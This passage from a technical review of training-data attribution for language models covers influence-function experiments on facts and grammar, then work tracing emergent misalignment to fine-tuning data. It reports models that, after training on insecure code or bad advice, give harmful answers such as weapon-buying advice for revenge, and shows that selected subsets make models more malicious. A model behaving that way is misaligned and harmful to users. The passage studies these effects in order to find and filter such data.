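They explain the gains by the loss of competing answers. If the corpus no longer mentions Warsaw, the model can't wrongly choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Ordinary variation between training runs could also contribute, and would cause about as many losses as gains. Some of the 261 lost facts may therefore not have depended on the removed sentences, so the low scores for facts may be partly a fault of the test.

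At most 26% of the top ten sentences for these facts contained both names. In K-FAC's top ten, 66% contained only one of them. This resembles Chang and colleagues' finding that text mentioning the answer can matter even if it doesn't state the fact. The best influence method did better than BM25 on facts, but ranking by the contrast between right and wrong answers put BM25 at a disadvantage. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the contrast leaves BM25 only the country names to search for. BM25 did substantially better when it used the correct statement alone.

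Many of the highly ranked sentences without the target property still looked relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that a boy is a "he" and so hurts "himself". Such sentences may give the model real evidence that the filter wasn't designed to catch, or they may only look plausible to a linguist. Retraining without them could show which is true, but counting how many of the top ten have the property can't.

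### Indirect evidence for grammar

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this retraining for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, and used EK-FAC to score every sentence by its influence on the models' grammatical preferences. For a correct sentence x⁺ and an incorrect one x⁻, they measured the preference by the loss

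$$\ell=\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big),\qquad m=\log p(x^{+})-\log p(x^{-}).$$

This loss changes smoothly, as the influence formula requires, whereas accuracy jumps from wrong to right. Pairs that the model already handles confidently contribute little, because the slope of the loss with respect to m is only 0.007 in size when m is 5, compared with 0.5 when the two sentences are equally likely.

For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, which they call *indirect evidence*. They removed these sentences from the training data, retrained from the same starting parameters with the data in the same order, and tested the new model on sentence pairs they hadn't used for scoring. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

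Removing the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more for all 15 phenomena in all five models, by an additional 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 rated most similar to the test vocabulary reduced accuracy less. The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points when a phenomenon's own indirect evidence was missing, but by only 0.3 points when another phenomenon's was missing.

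The selected sentences often had part of the relevant structure. One test item required a model to choose "themselves" in a sentence with a relative clause between the subject and the pronoun. One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the pronoun and its subject but no relative clause. For the 11 phenomena where this overlap could be measured, the indirect evidence met the structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Its vocabulary was only slightly closer to the test items than theirs.

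This is the strongest evidence that influence scores can reveal something a researcher hadn't thought to look for. It supports Sindlinger and colleagues' view that many of the apparent misses were relevant. Two of the comparisons need care, however:

- Removing indirect evidence also did more damage than removing directly relevant sentences, for the five phenomena with at least 60,000 of them. But the indirect sentences were the highest-scoring ones, while Dai and colleagues picked the direct sentences at random.
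- Directly relevant sentences made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential. For ten phenomena the corpus contained fewer than 60,000 such sentences in total, so this share would have been limited even if all of them had ranked at the top.

Accuracy also tended to fall most where the models were weakest. On one kind of question, they chose the correct sentence only 31% of the time before any removal, so a further fall can't mean they lost a rule they had learned. All the test sentences came from templates, and removing the indirect evidence may have changed the models' preferences for particular templates more than their grasp of grammar.

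The experiment took about 5,700 GPU-hours for models far smaller than any in commercial use. For larger models, researchers have mostly tested attribution on fine-tuning data, where retraining takes much less compute.

### Concept Influence and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Attribution is difficult here because the training data and the behaviour may have no words or topic in common.

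An ordinary influence function would take a harmful answer as the query, and the scores would mostly reflect the answer's topic. One model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free speech. The influential training data for this answer covered topics such as legal terms and tax relief.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure something else. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. Certain directions in the space of these numbers correspond to traits such as malice or flattery, and researchers can find them by, for instance, training a simple classifier on the activations. If v is such a direction and a(x; θ) stands for the activations on a test text x, the product of the two shows how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence puts this product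 in place of the query's loss:

$$C_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v^{\top}a(x;\theta)\big)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta).$$

The minus sign, which Kowal and colleagues leave out, makes the score positive when training on z strengthens the trait. The rest of the calculation is the same as for an ordinary influence function and takes about as long.

The Concept Influence paper tested its method on four fine-tuning sets containing bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or faulty mathematics. Half the examples in each set were harmless. After the examples were ranked, the model was retrained without those at the top or bottom, and another language model rated the result from 0 to 100 for "evil". Concept Influence separated the data better than ordinary influence functions on all four sets. In some cases, a model trained only on the top 10–20% of the examples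 was more malicious than one trained on everything. For insecure code, the rating was about 1 after training on the full set and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

These results come from retraining, so they are good evidence that the rankings identify groups of harmful examples. They don't rule out that ordinary influence functions can do the same. Concept Influence used a direction built to represent the trait, while the ordinary method relied on the wording of individual answers to represent it. A contrast between a malicious and a harmless answer to the same question, like the one Sindlinger and colleagues used, would have given the ordinary method a clearer target.

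Kowal and colleagues also report that Concept Influence ranked conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression highly, and that these themes came mostly from the harmful half of the data. The top theme under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top theme under ordinary influence, but that ratio means little because one score measures a change in activation and the other a change in loss.

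### A pointwise shortcut

Kowal and colleagues derive two faster methods from Concept Influence by replacing the curvature matrix, and then the link between training and test inputs, with identity matrices. *Projection Difference* compares the activations on a training answer with those on the answer the model would have written itself, and measures the difference along v. *Vector Filter* leaves out the model's own answer, so the score is simply

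$$s(z)=v^{\top}a(z).$$

This pointwise score needs one forward pass per training example, though the direction v still supplies a target. On 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference 142 and Concept Influence 1,170, excluding the time to fit the curvature.

The shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour being studied, as with bad medical advice. They were unreliable for faulty mathematics, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum contains nothing overtly malicious, so its activations may not point towards malice even if training on it makes the model more malicious, and only the gradient methods estimate the effect of training.

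Vector Filter, the simplest method, worked best on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a set of human-written conversations in which 2–3% of the entries are toxic. Training on the full set raised the model's score on a test of conversation skills from 38 to 67, and its rating for evil from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same conversation score, with an evil rating of 0.8. The evil ratings are all very low on a scale of 100, so the experiment is better evidence that the method keeps useful data than that it prevents serious harm.

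### From a high score to a cause

These studies tested large groups of texts by retraining without them. Dai and colleagues removed 60,000 sentences at a time, and Kowal and colleagues removed large parts of a fine-tuning set. Neither result implies that any one of those texts made a difference. A high score is a good reason to suspect a text, but showing that the text caused an output would still take repeated leave-one-out retraining.

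Reading only the highest-ranked documents can also give the wrong idea of where a behaviour comes from. Suppose a million documents each lower the loss on a polite reply by 0.000001, while a hundred documents on the same topic as the reply each lower it by 0.0001. The hundred would fill the top of the ranking, but if the effects are additive, they lower the loss by a total of 0.01, while the million lower it by 1. Summing the scores for each type of document would reveal the larger source, provided that small errors in the individual scores don't accumulate too.

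The scores also don't show how the network produces the behaviour. Two models could learn to add from the same documents, one by memorising sums and the other by carrying digits, so finding that a page of worked sums was influential would not show which method a model uses. Concept Influence draws on the network's internal workings only through a direction that someone has already found for the concept.

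The scores also cover only the data someone chose to score. Most developers of large models don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders often can't examine it. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, Kowal and colleagues scored only the fine-tuning examples. Those examples may have strengthened a malicious character the model had already learned from fiction or web forums, but finding that source would require scoring the pretraining text.
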